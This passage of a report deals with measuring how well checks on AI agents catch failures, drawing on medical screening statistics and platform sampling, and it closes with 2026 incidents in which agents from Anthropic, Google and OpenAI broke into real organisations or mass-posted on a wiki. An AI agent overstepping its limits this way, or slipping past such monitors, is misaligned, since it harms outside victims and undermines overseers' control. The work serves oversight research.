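An analyst who judges the check by the harm that occurred can underestimate it. In the running example, staff stop 45 of the 80 flagged failures in time. The other 35 cause harm, as do the 20 failures that the check missed. Only 35 of the 55 harmful failures had an alarm, so recall appears to be 64% instead of 80%. If staff stopped all 80 flagged failures, only the 20 missed failures would cause harm, and the check would appear to have caught nothing.

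The same problem affects estimates of H, the time a failure takes to cause harm. When staff stop a run after 20 minutes, they learn only that H was longer than 20 minutes. Statisticians call this a censored observation and have standard methods for handling it. These methods usually assume that the stopped runs would have gone on much like the others. Staff tend to break that assumption because they stop the most alarming runs first.

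One remedy is to run the check without acting on its alarms. The organisation records the alarms, lets the system carry on and later compares them with what happened. This suits a new check that runs alongside existing safeguards, because nobody loses protection they already had. It is much harder to justify once staff believe that the check works, because they would knowingly be ignoring reports of serious failures. A compromise is to act on only the most severe alarms, although the organisation then cannot learn what would have happened if it had ignored them.

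Another remedy is to withhold the response at random. If staff responded to 540 of the 1,080 alarms in the running example and ignored the other 540, each group would contain about 40 true alarms. About 40 harms would occur in the ignored group and about 17 or 18 in the other. The organisation would estimate from this difference that responding to every alarm prevents 45 harms, with a 95% interval of roughly 16 to 74. The interval is wide because most of the alarms are false. During the experiment, more than 20 harms would occur that staff could have prevented.

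A medical example shows why such a trial can still be worthwhile. *Electronic Health Record Alerts for Acute Kidney Injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of 6,030 hospital patients whose records indicated sudden kidney damage. Software alerted the doctors of a randomly chosen half and sent no alerts for the rest. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group had died, needed dialysis or suffered further kidney damage, compared with 20.9% in the other group. At the two non-teaching hospitals, more patients died in the alert group (15.6% against 8.6%). The researchers had no clear explanation for this result, which came from a minority of the patients, but without the group that had no alerts, nobody would have had reason to doubt that the alerts helped.

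Real uncertainty about whether alerts benefited patients justified that trial. An AI developer could rarely claim the same uncertainty about an alarm that an agent is breaking into another company. The people at risk of harm may also have no say in the experiment, just as Hugging Face had none in OpenAI's evaluation. Random withholding is easier to defend for minor failures in a closed environment, with an independent person who can end the trial. For serious alarms, the organisation can instead compare two active responses, such as pausing the run immediately and removing its network access while a person watches.

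Blind review avoids most of the ethical difficulty. Staff respond to every alarm as usual, and reviewers later read the record only up to the moment of the alarm, so they don't know whether anyone intervened or how the case ended. They can judge whether a failure had already occurred and how dangerous the situation looked. They still have to guess what would have happened without a response, so blind review is better for estimating precision than how much harm the response prevented.

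### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has required staff to pause an activity when its monitoring identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the flag is false. The monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page.

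If the alert on 27 June had triggered a page, the rule would have prohibited the decision staff made that day. They decided that the run could continue even though they had not concluded that the alert was false, and the rule does not allow that.

This caution interrupts some harmless work. Suppose all 1,080 alarms in the running example paged staff, who could clear 900 of the 1,000 false ones in time. They would have to pause the other 180 runs, 80 of which had real failures. A developer might well accept that, but staff who see that most pauses were unnecessary could start clearing alarms that are probably, rather than conclusively, false.

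A log would need an entry for every page, created by the paging system rather than the responders, to show that OpenAI keeps the rule. Besides the details needed for any alarm, each entry should give the times when someone answered and when the activity stopped. The stop time should come from the computers running the job, because the incident of 20 September showed that an automatic stop can fail. A page counts as handled correctly only if staff proved it was a false alarm within 30 minutes or the activity had stopped by then. Letting the activity continue because it was "real but not serious" would count as a breach. If the rule covered the alert of 20 September, staff missed the deadline by at least an hour and a half.

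A perfect score could still hide problems. Only the most severe alerts trigger a page, so an organisation could comply by rating fewer alerts severe. This could happen by accident, and Mediafax reported that OpenAI's monitoring had not given some of the related cases the severity the company expected. An outside reviewer should read a random sample of the lower-rated alerts and of the pages that staff dismissed as false. If most dismissals came in the last minute or two before the deadline, the reviewer should also ask whether staff had settled those cases or were only trying to avoid a pause.

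## Audits of what the check let through

Staff who investigate only alarms will never find a miss. In the running example, they would know of 80 failures, all flagged, so the check's recall would appear to be 100%. Every harmless run they examined would be a false alarm, so the check's specificity would appear to be zero. Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that when doctors perform the definitive test only on patients whose first test was positive, they overestimate the first test's sensitivity and underestimate its specificity.

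To find misses directly, the organisation has to examine silent cases, the runs that the check read and did not flag.

### The Begg and Greenes correction

An audit that examines only a few silent cases can overstate a check's sensitivity if the analysis ignores how few were examined. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example in which 500 patients have a scan for cancer. The scan flags 100 of them, of whom 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and five of those have cancer. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan flagged 50 of 55 cancers, which suggests a sensitivity of 91%. But three-quarters of the flagged patients had a biopsy and only a tenth of the others did, so most of the cancers the scan missed are not in the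 data.

Begg and Greenes published a simple correction in 1983. It takes the failure rate among the examined cases and applies it to all cases with the same test result. Two-thirds of the flagged patients with biopsies had cancer, so about 67 of the 100 flagged patients probably have it. One in eight of the patients with normal scans and biopsies had cancer, so about 50 of those 400 probably have it. The corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%, and the specificity rises from 58% to 91%. In general, the corrected recall is

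Aa / (Aa + Sb)

where A is the number of alarms, a the share of examined alarms that are true, S the number of silent cases and b the share of examined silent cases that contain a failure.

The correction works only if the examined cases are typical of all cases with the same result. If staff open a silent run because a customer complained about it, the corrected recall will be too low, since such runs contain more failures than most. Choosing silent cases at random avoids this. If several checks influence which cases staff examine, the correction has to account for each combination of results. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the correction to three screening tests.

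Reviewers also need to apply the same standard to alarms and to cases that raised no alarm. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones inflates both sensitivity and specificity. An organisation would make this mistake if people investigated its alarms thoroughly while a language model skimmed the sample of cases without alarms.

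Even a correct calculation is unreliable when the sample contains few misses. In the scan example, finding two cancers among the 40 biopsies instead of five would have raised the corrected sensitivity from 57% to 77%. Finding one would have raised it to 87%, and finding none to 100%. Cronin and Vickers found the same problem in published research. A study of a test for cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because none of its examined patients had a missed cancer. Cronin and Vickers calculated that a single missed cancer would have reduced the figure to 70%. A much larger study of a heart scan found 32 misses, and its estimate of 65% would have changed only to 68% with 25 misses or 62% with 40.

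### Auditing the running example

Suppose the staff review 3,000 silent runs picked at random and find no failures. By the rule of three, when a random sample of n cases contains no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, which here is 0.1%. With about 999,000 silent runs, the check could still have missed about 1,000 failures. It caught 80, so its recall could be as low as 80 out of 1,080, or 7%.

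The audit rules out some possibilities that the alarm log left open. With 8,000 failures and a recall of 1%, the sample would have contained about 24 misses. With 800 failures and a recall of 10%, it would have contained about two on average, with about an 11% chance of containing none, so the audit can't exclude a recall of 10%.

With 20 misses among the silent runs, an audit of this size has a 94% chance of finding none of them. If it finds one, the Begg and Greenes correction estimates 333 misses and a recall of 19%. The estimated recall is therefore either 100% or at most 19%, though the true recall is 80%.

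The next table gives the limits for larger audits that find no failures. The last column gives the chance that an audit finds none when the check has missed 20.

| Silent runs reviewed | Most misses possible | Lowest recall possible | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 7% | 94% |
| 10,000 | 300 | 21% | 82% |
| 37,500 | 80 | 50% | 47% |
| 150,000 | 20 | 80% | 4% |

At ten minutes per review, 3,000 reviews would take 500 hours and 37,500 would take 6,250 hours, or more than three years of full-time work for one person. The larger audit would have about an even chance of finding at least one miss. If it found exactly one, the lowest possible recall would be about 39% instead of 50%.

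### Sampling high-scoring cases more heavily

Staff can find more misses for the same effort if they concentrate on silent runs with scores just below the threshold. Suppose the 10,000 highest-scoring silent runs contain 15 of the 20 misses. If staff review 2,000 of these and 1,000 of the other 989,000, they will find three misses on average, compared with 0.06 in a random audit of the same size.

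To estimate the total number of misses, the staff must weight each sampled run by one divided by its chance of selection. A high-scoring run had a one in five chance, so it counts as five runs, and the three misses, all high-scoring, represent 15. A low-scoring run had a chance of about one in 989, so it counts as 989. If the staff forgot the weights and applied the raw rate of three in 3,000 to all the runs that raised no alarm, they would estimate 1,000 misses.

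The audit gives engineers real misses to study and shows that the check misses some failures near its threshold. The estimate of 15 misses is still rough, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 44. The evidence on low-scoring runs is weaker than before. Finding no failures in 1,000 of them is consistent with as many as about 3,000 misses among all low-scoring runs, so recall could be as low as 3%. A single miss in that sample would add 989 to the estimated number of misses and reduce the estimated recall from 84% to 7%.

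Failures that score low are often kinds that the check cannot recognise, such as lies when it looks for destructive commands. Staff who use the check's own score to choose which runs to audit will therefore tend to miss these failures. Scores from a second check, built differently, may help staff find some of them, but staff still need a random sample of low-scoring runs to estimate how many remain.

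Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, uses weighted sampling every day to measure how often users see content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the system. An item's chance of selection is proportional to C(s + ε), where C is its number of views, s is a risk score from another model and ε is a small constant that gives even the lowest-scoring item some chance. A language model then labels the selected items. The estimated share of views that went to violating content is

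Σ(CY/p) / Σ(C/p)

where Y is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, p is the item's chance of selection and the sums run over the sample.

In three policy areas, the samples contained between 6 and 11.4 times as many violations as samples weighted only by views. In a simulation where 0.5% of items were violations, using the risk score made the 95% interval 46% narrower, but weighting too heavily by score widened it. When Dobi and colleagues used the fourth power of the score, violations made up 20% of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the ordinary score because a few items with a very small chance of selection had such large weights that they dominated the estimate.

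Dobi and colleagues also made the risk scores worse at separating violations from harmless items. The average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value, but the interval became up to 63% wider. Most violations still had moderate or high scores, so the simulation did not test the hardest case for an audit, a large group of failures with scores close to zero.

### Reviewers who make mistakes

The calculations so far assume that reviewers recognise every failure they read. If they recognise only 70% and find none in 3,000 random silent runs, the check could still have missed about 1,430 failures, and its recall could be as low as 5%.

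Wrongly calling a harmless run a failure distorts the estimated recall even more. If reviewers did this for 0.5% of harmless runs, the audit would produce about 15 apparent misses. Scaled up to all silent runs, that would be about 5,000, and the estimated recall would fall below 2%. A second person should therefore judge every apparent miss independently. Some of the runs judged harmless also need a second reading, to find failures that the first reviewers overlooked.

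Dobi and colleagues compared the decisions of single human reviewers, panels of three and several language models with the verdicts of policy experts. A majority vote of three people scored about three points higher than one person on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. In one policy area, the recall of single language models ranged from 14 points below that of one human reviewer to four points above it. Two audits of the same sample could therefore give quite different results if they used different models.

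### The Rogan and Gladen estimator

Analysts sometimes know how many cases a check flagged and have separate estimates of its recall and specificity, but nobody has judged the individual alarms. Rogan and Gladen published a method for this situation in 1978. It rearranges the formula for the expected number of alarms to find the base rate π from the flagged share p, the recall r and the specificity s:

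π = (p + s − 1) / (r + s − 1)

In the running example, p is 0.00108, r is 0.8 and s is 0.999. The formula gives a base rate of 0.0001, or 100 failures in a million runs, which is correct. But very small errors in the assumed specificity change the result greatly.

| Assumed specificity | Estimated failures in a million runs |
|---|---|
| 99.95% | 725 |
| 99.90% | 100 |
| 99.89% | −25 |

An increase of 0.05 percentage points raises the estimate about sevenfold, and a decrease of 0.01 points makes it negative. An error in recall matters much less. Assuming a recall of 40% instead of 80% would double the estimate to 200.

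The estimate is this sensitive because false alarms make up about 93% of all alarms, and the formula subtracts them to find the small remainder. To estimate the number of failures to within 25, staff would need to examine about ten million harmless runs, ten times as many as the organisation has. Pinterest has the same difficulty with rare violations, so it sizes its validation samples by the number of harmless items they need to contain.

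In the running example, staff can avoid the problem because they have judged every alarm and can divide the 80 true alarms by the recall. But recall is an input to the Rogan and Gladen formula, so recall has to come from an audit of silent cases or from tests with known failures.

### Corrections for language-model judges

Reading the runs that raised no alarm takes a long time, so an organisation may want a language model to do it. Dobi and colleagues report that language-model labelling cut operational costs by more than 90% compared with human review. The model's errors still need correcting. Researchers have recently tested ways to do this, mostly in experiments on how often a model's answers are correct or how often people prefer them. These outcomes are common, so the results may not apply to rare failures.

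*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the Rogan and Gladen correction to language-model judges. In a simulation, the judge accepted 90% of correct answers and rejected 70% of incorrect ones, so a model that was 30% accurate would appear to be 48% accurate. The usual 95% intervals around the raw scores almost never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

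The researchers then tested the method on Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two models and choose the better one. They used the human votes to calculate how often each of six models won, and checked whether a language-model judge would rank the models in the same order. The table gives the share of 100 random splits of the data in which the judge's ranking was exactly right.

| Judge | Share of data used to estimate the judge's errors | Raw verdicts | Corrected verdicts |
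|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

The correction helped the two judges whose raw rankings were poor. It made GPT-4.1's results worse when there was little human-labelled data, because errors in the estimated recall and specificity outweighed the bias the correction removed. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the corrected intervals for the win rates were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

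Lee and colleagues also asked when a corrected judge gives more precise estimates than the same number of human labels alone. None of the seven judges they examined on Chatbot Arena did, but GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark. The corrected estimate can be much less precise when failures are rare. By their variance formula, using the check in the running example as the judge would give a corrected base rate with about 16 times the variance of an estimate from the same number of human labels on random runs.

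The correction also depends on the judge making errors at the same rates on the new data. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when those rates change. He focused on r + s − 1, the denominator of the Rogan and Gladen fraction, because dividing by a small number magnifies any error. On MMLU-Pro biology questions, this denominator was 0.38 when the judge Mistral Large assessed one model's answers and only 0.09 when it assessed another's. In one case, applying the judge's error rates on one model's answers to both models made the better model appear worse, and the interval excluded the true value. An organisation that measured its check's recall on last year's agents could make the same mistake by applying that figure to this year's.

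A small labelled sample can leave a check's error rates very uncertain, even if those rates stay constant. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments from scientific peer reviews were similar. In 164 pairs with known answers, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched three of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers used these rates to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs. This correction would lower a raw estimate of 5% similar pairs to about 2%. But the 95% Wilson interval for three errors in 94 runs from 1.1% to 9.0%. If nearly all the 65,704 pairs were dissimilar, GPT-5.4 could have produced between about 700 and 5,900 false matches.

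Prediction-powered inference is another way to combine a few human labels with many automated ones, and *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes its growing use in AI evaluation. The basic version takes the automated judge's average verdict on all cases and adds the average difference between the human and automated verdicts on the labelled cases. A later version, PPI++, adjusts the weight given to the judge's verdicts, so a poor judge does less harm. Most versions assume that earlier results do not influence which cases people label. Auditors who find one failure and then look for similar runs break this assumption, so they should keep those runs out of the estimate.

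Basic prediction-powered inference can fail badly when the judge scores on a different scale from the human labels. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) estimated models' win rates from 100 human labels and a judge's scores. Human labels alone gave a mean squared error of 0.0014, or a typical error of about four percentage points. The basic method gave 0.495, or about 70 points. Rescaling the judge's scores to match the labels removed the problem, but the error was then only about 2% lower than with human labels alone.

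The choice between the two corrections depends partly on how the organisation picked its labelled cases. Fiedler reports that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found PPI++ more precise than the Rogan and Gladen estimator. But Lee and colleagues show that basic prediction-powered inference is biased if the labelled set has a different base rate from the data of interest. With the judge from their simulation, a labelled set in which 25% of answers were correct would give an estimate of 40% for a model whose true accuracy was 50%. The Rogan and Gladen estimator would still give 50% on average. Organisations often add extra failures to their labelled sets because random samples contain so few, and they would have to reweight those sets before using prediction-powered inference.

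### How online platforms sample what users see

Online platforms have audited their automated checks by random sampling for years. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, estimates the "prevalence" of violating content, meaning the share of all content views that were of content that broke its rules. Reviewers label the content in samples of views. For some violations, Meta samples more heavily where they are more likely and gives a 95% range for the result. Two people may review the same sample, with a third to settle disagreements.

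Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives the following estimates.

| Content | Platform | Last quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | Facebook | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% |
| Violent and graphic content | Facebook | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% |
| Violent and graphic content | Instagram | 0.09–0.10% | 0.14–0.15% |

A simple random sample would need more than a million views to give a range as narrow as 0.07–0.08%. Failures in the running example are about seven times rarer than the violations in that range. When Meta finds too few violations for a precise estimate, it publishes only an upper limit. In Meta's example, a limit of 0.04% means that no more than four views in 10,000 contained terrorist propaganda. By the rule of three, a random sample of 7,500 views with no violations would support that limit.

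Prevalence measures what got past Meta's checks or was caught too late, but it can't be used to calculate their recall because the sample excludes content that Meta removed before anyone saw it. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes a separate sample of the content Meta acted on. Precision in that sample was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram in the first half of 2026. The Begg and Greenes correction also needs one sample of flagged cases and one of unflagged cases. But Meta's precision counts pieces of content while its prevalence counts views, so an outsider can't combine the two to estimate recall.

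A change in how reviewers work can look like a change in what is on the platform. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) explains that the measured prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% because the company had improved its reviewers' training and workflow. Better training also raised the figure for violent content on Facebook in 2024, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024). The earlier figures were probably too low because reviewers had overlooked violations.

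The drop in adult nudity on Facebook in 2026 is harder to interpret. Meta attributes it to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. But in March 2026 Meta had announced that it would use AI tools to measure prevalence, starting with its next reports, so part of the drop could come from the change in measurement. Meta could separate the two effects by having its old and new reviewers label the same sample of views.

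YouTube publishes a similar figure, the Violative View Rate. It fell from 0.63–0.72% in the last quarter of 2017 to 0.08–0.09% in the last quarter of 2024, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement*. The rate also depends on what the rules prohibit. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* notes that stricter rules on online gambling slightly raised it in 2025.

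Platforms choose their own samples, reviewers and definitions, and outsiders usually cannot check them. Meta's prevalence estimates cover parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90% of views, but exclude private messages. In June 2026, Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* covered outside research that found a sharp rise in hate speech. Meta replied that its data showed stable prevalence throughout 2025. The researchers and Meta may have measured different content. It would help to settle the disagreement if both sides labelled the same random sample.

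Random samples can also reveal problems that users do not report. Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the prevalence of violations on Pinterest and the number of confirmed user reports. Some users do not report content they were looking for, and rare violations produce too few reports to reveal a trend.

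## Failures that someone else found

People discover some failures without an audit. A customer notices missing files, an engineer finds a change that nobody asked for, or another company traces a break-in to the agent's developer. For each of these failures, the organisation can look up whether its check had raised an alarm. The share that the check flagged is an estimate of its recall.

Counting how many of these failures the check flagged tests recall directly, because it starts from failures instead of alarms. It also takes much less work than a random audit, in which staff read thousands of harmless runs for every miss they find. But the organisation doesn't choose which failures people find, and it has to leave out any that they found because of an alarm. The check flagged most of those, so including them would make its recall look too high.

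### Interval cancers in breast screening

Breast screening programmes have long used interval cancers for this kind of test. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a woman's negative screening result and before her next invitation. She usually notices symptoms herself, so the discovery does not depend on the screening.

Programmes count these cancers by linking records. For *Tumor phenotype and breast density in distinct categories of interval cancer*, researchers in Spain merged screening registers with cancer registries and hospital discharge data, then used diagnosis dates to identify the interval cancers. The count depends on how long after a negative screening the programme includes new diagnoses. The Norwegian study *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* included cancers diagnosed up to 24 months afterwards, and a shorter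 period would have given a lower rate for the same women. Programmes that screen every two years typically record between 8.4 and 21.1 interval cancers per 10,000 screenings, according to *Radiological features of screening-detected and interval breast cancers and subsequent survival*.

Radiologists review the earlier mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, to find out which of these cancers were misses. They sort each case into one of four categories, and many turn out not to be misses. All four categories have a rough equivalent in the monitoring of AI agents.

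| Category | What the mammograms show | Equivalent for a check on agents |
|---|---|---|
| True interval cancer | The earlier image shows no cancer. | The failure began after the check had read the run. |
| Minimal signs | The earlier image shows a slight, unspecific change. | The record contained a hint that would not have justified an alarm. |
| Missed cancer | The earlier image shows a cancer that the readers overlooked. | The record showed the failure and the check did not flag it. |
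| Occult cancer | The cancer is invisible on a mammogram even at diagnosis. | The failure left no trace in the data that the check reads. |

*Evaluation of the interval cancer rate and its determinants* reports that 54.5% of interval cancers in the Girona region of Spain were true interval cancers and 13.6% were missed. In another Spanish programme, the shares were 39.5% and 21.0%. *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* gives shares of 57.8% and 17.7% for a Welsh review of 692 cases, and 55% and 22% for an Italian review of 130. In Wales, 77.5% of the women with true interval cancers were alive ten years later, compared with 55% of those whose cancers the readers had missed.

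The classification can greatly change the estimated sensitivity. Suppose a programme detects 50 cancers in 10,000 screenings and 15 interval cancers follow. Its sensitivity is 77% if all 15 count as misses, but 94% if only the three that readers overlooked are counted. The lower figure better indicates how well the programme protects women between screenings, while the higher one describes how well its readers interpret what is visible. A developer that reports recall should likewise explain whether it counted failures that left no trace in the check's input.

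Hindsight can distort the classification, because a radiologist who knows where a tumour appeared may see hints of it that nobody would have acted on. The Spanish panels therefore judged the screening mammogram alone before they saw the later one. The Italian reviewers read the cancer cases mixed with negative screenings, without knowing which were which. An organisation could do the same with agent logs by mixing records of known failures with records of ordinary runs.

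### The Lincoln and Petersen formula

Doctors eventually diagnose most interval cancers, so a cancer registry counts nearly all of them. Many agent failures, however, may go unnoticed. Suppose that in the running example people independently find 20 of the 100 failures, and that the check had flagged 16 of those 20. The organisation then knows of 84 failures, 80 of which the check flagged. Dividing 80 by 84 gives a recall of 95%, which is too high because it leaves out the failures that neither the check nor the people found.

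Biologists face the same problem when they count fish. They catch some, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch carries marks, the first batch was probably about a fifth of the population. The Lincoln and Petersen formula estimates the total as

N = n₁n₂ / m

where n₁ is the number of failures the check flagged, n₂ the number people found and m the number on both lists. Here N is 80 × 20 / 16, or 100. The estimated recall is m/n₂, or 80%.

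With only 20 independent finds, the 95% interval for recall is wide, from about 56% to 94%, which puts the total between 85 and 142 failures. But to establish that recall was at least 56%, a random audit would have to cover nearly 50,000 silent runs and find no failures. If the two lists had no failure in common, the formula would divide by zero. A small-sample version by the statistician Douglas Chapman, (n₁+1)(n₂+1)/(m+1) − 1, avoids this and gives a total of 99 here.

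The staff also have to match the lists correctly. A customer's complaint that "some files vanished last week" may or may not describe a failure that the check flagged. If the staff missed four of the 16 matches, they would estimate a recall of 60% and a total of 133 failures.

### When both lists contain the same conspicuous failures

The formula assumes that people are as likely to find a failure the check missed as one it flagged. This is often false, since a deleted database is easy for both to notice and a subtle lie in a report is hard for both. Let k be the number of times likelier people are to find a flagged failure than a missed one. Recall r then satisfies

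r / (1 − r) = m / [k(n₂ − m)]

When the check flags 16 of the 20 failures that people found, the right-hand side is 4/k. The table gives the recall and the total number of failures for several values of k.

| How likely people are to find a flagged failure, compared with a missed one | Recall | Total failures |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter as likely | 94% | 85 |
| Equally likely | 80% | 100 |
| 4 times as likely | 50% | 160 |
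| 16 times as likely | 20% | 400 |

All four rows fit the same two lists. The last row could arise if there were 100 conspicuous failures and 300 subtle ones. Of the conspicuous failures, the check flags 80 and people find 20. Neither finds any of the subtle ones. The formula then gives the correct recall for conspicuous failures, but the organisation would be wrong to apply that figure to all 400.

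Customers' reports can also make recall look too low. A good response to alarms keeps flagged failures from reaching customers, so their reports contain too few of them. Counting only the failures that caused harm has the same effect.

An organisation can reduce the problem by estimating recall separately for each kind of failure, though 20 reports are too few to divide into many groups. It also helps if the people find failures in a completely different way from the check. An accountant who compares an agent's payments with the bank's records does not rely on the agent's transcript, so a lie that fools the check may not fool her.

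Software engineers have tried using capture-recapture to estimate how many defects remain in a document or piece of code. Several inspectors read it separately, and the estimate is based on the overlap between their lists of defects. Briand, El Emam and colleagues compared such estimates with known defect counts in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (2000). With too few inspectors, no model was accurate enough, and the estimates could fall well short of the real number. The researchers recommended a model that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. A review by Petersson, Thelin and colleagues, *Capture–recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004), found that most evaluations favoured the same model, but that there were few accounts of engineers using it in practice.

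This record is a warning for anyone who relies on one check and one reporting channel, which is like having only two inspectors. Underestimating the number of failures makes the estimated recall too high.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals can sometimes apply one definition of failure to every patient, which is better than relying on a partial second list. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021).

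The researchers examined 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital and used patient records to identify 2,552 with sepsis, whether or not the model had flagged them. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 843 of these, a sensitivity of 33%. It flagged 6,971 hospitalisations in all (18%), and only 12% of those involved sepsis. Doctors had also recognised many of the flagged cases themselves. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 whom doctors had not promptly treated with antibiotics.

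Epic released a new version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. They set the threshold at each site so that the model would flag 60% of sepsis cases. Precision then ranged from 13% to 26% with the new version and from 7% to 14% with the original. The new version is clearly better, but the researchers chose the 60%, so the study doesn't show recall at the thresholds hospitals actually use. The score needed to reach 60% varied from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its threshold from elsewhere could have much lower recall than it expected.

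The researchers also excluded from these figures patients who met the criteria for sepsis within their first hour and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against using the model's scores for them. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases, and counting them as misses would lower the model's sensitivity from 60% to 42%. Leaving them out is reasonable in a test of prediction, but a hospital that wants to know how many of its sepsis patients get a warning should include them.

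The definition of sepsis may also not have been independent of the alerts. It requires signs of organ damage and a suspected infection, and the researchers identified suspected infections by whether doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. The new version was sending live alerts during the study, which may have prompted some doctors to place those orders, making flagged patients more likely to count as sepsis cases.

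The measured burden of false alerts depends heavily on what counts as one case. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) found that the new version of the model had a precision of 14.5% when each hospitalisation counted as one case. When each prediction counted separately, precision was about 4%, or roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. Results also vary between settings, so a hospital has little reason to trust a figure from somewhere else. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* notes that sepsis alerts in emergency departments have had sensitivities from 10% to 100%.

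### AI incidents that came to light late in 2026

Several break-ins by AI agents became known in 2026, weeks or months after they happened. The next table is based on Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

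| Incident | Who found it, and how | Delay | Was a check in place? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude models broke into three organisations, beginning in April. | Anthropic, by reviewing old evaluation runs | About three months for the earliest; Anthropic found all three by 24 July | No. The usual monitoring and misuse classifiers were not running. |
| Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May. | The testing firm Irregular told the affected developers in late July, though Google may have known earlier. | Up to about two months; about four until Google confirmed it publicly | Unclear. Google says that its safety checks worked as intended. |
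| An OpenAI agent entered an Australian Medicare statistics portal on 19 June. | OpenAI, by reviewing old evaluation and training runs | Up to 54 days; OpenAI had documented it by 12 August | The agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. OpenAI credits its review, not an alarm. |

Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. It examined 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six that had led to break-ins, or about one in 23,500. In each case, Claude was looking for a hidden piece of information, and its instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access. The machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular.

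Anthropic could not have relied on the victims to report the intrusions. When it published its account, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Hugging Face did detect the intrusion into its own systems before OpenAI traced the cause, but outsiders may detect very few such failures, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence of safety.

An outsider's check can also catch a failure without the developer learning of it. One Claude model published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. PyPI's automated security removed the package after about an hour, but Anthropic learned of the incident only through its own review.

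Google confirmed the Gemini incident on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported it, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Google argued that it had not needed to announce the incident because its safety checks had worked as intended. Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that Gemini stopped in all three cases once it identified the companies as real. This is evidence of how the model behaved after it gained access, but it does not show that a separate check detected the break-ins. Google could settle the question by publishing the time of the first alarm, if there was one.

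In the Medicare case, the agent was researching medical spending when it found a way into the portal. It read non-public data, although OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records. After the discovery, OpenAI took another 29 days to notify Services Australia, the agency responsible, and attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", as ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports. OpenAI's email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where the agency's staff first saw it almost 36 hours later.

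In early September, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported another episode, in which OpenAI's agents had made about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers reconstructed deleted pages from its edit history, which did not depend on OpenAI's logs. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged it had not disclosed the incident publicly and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour.

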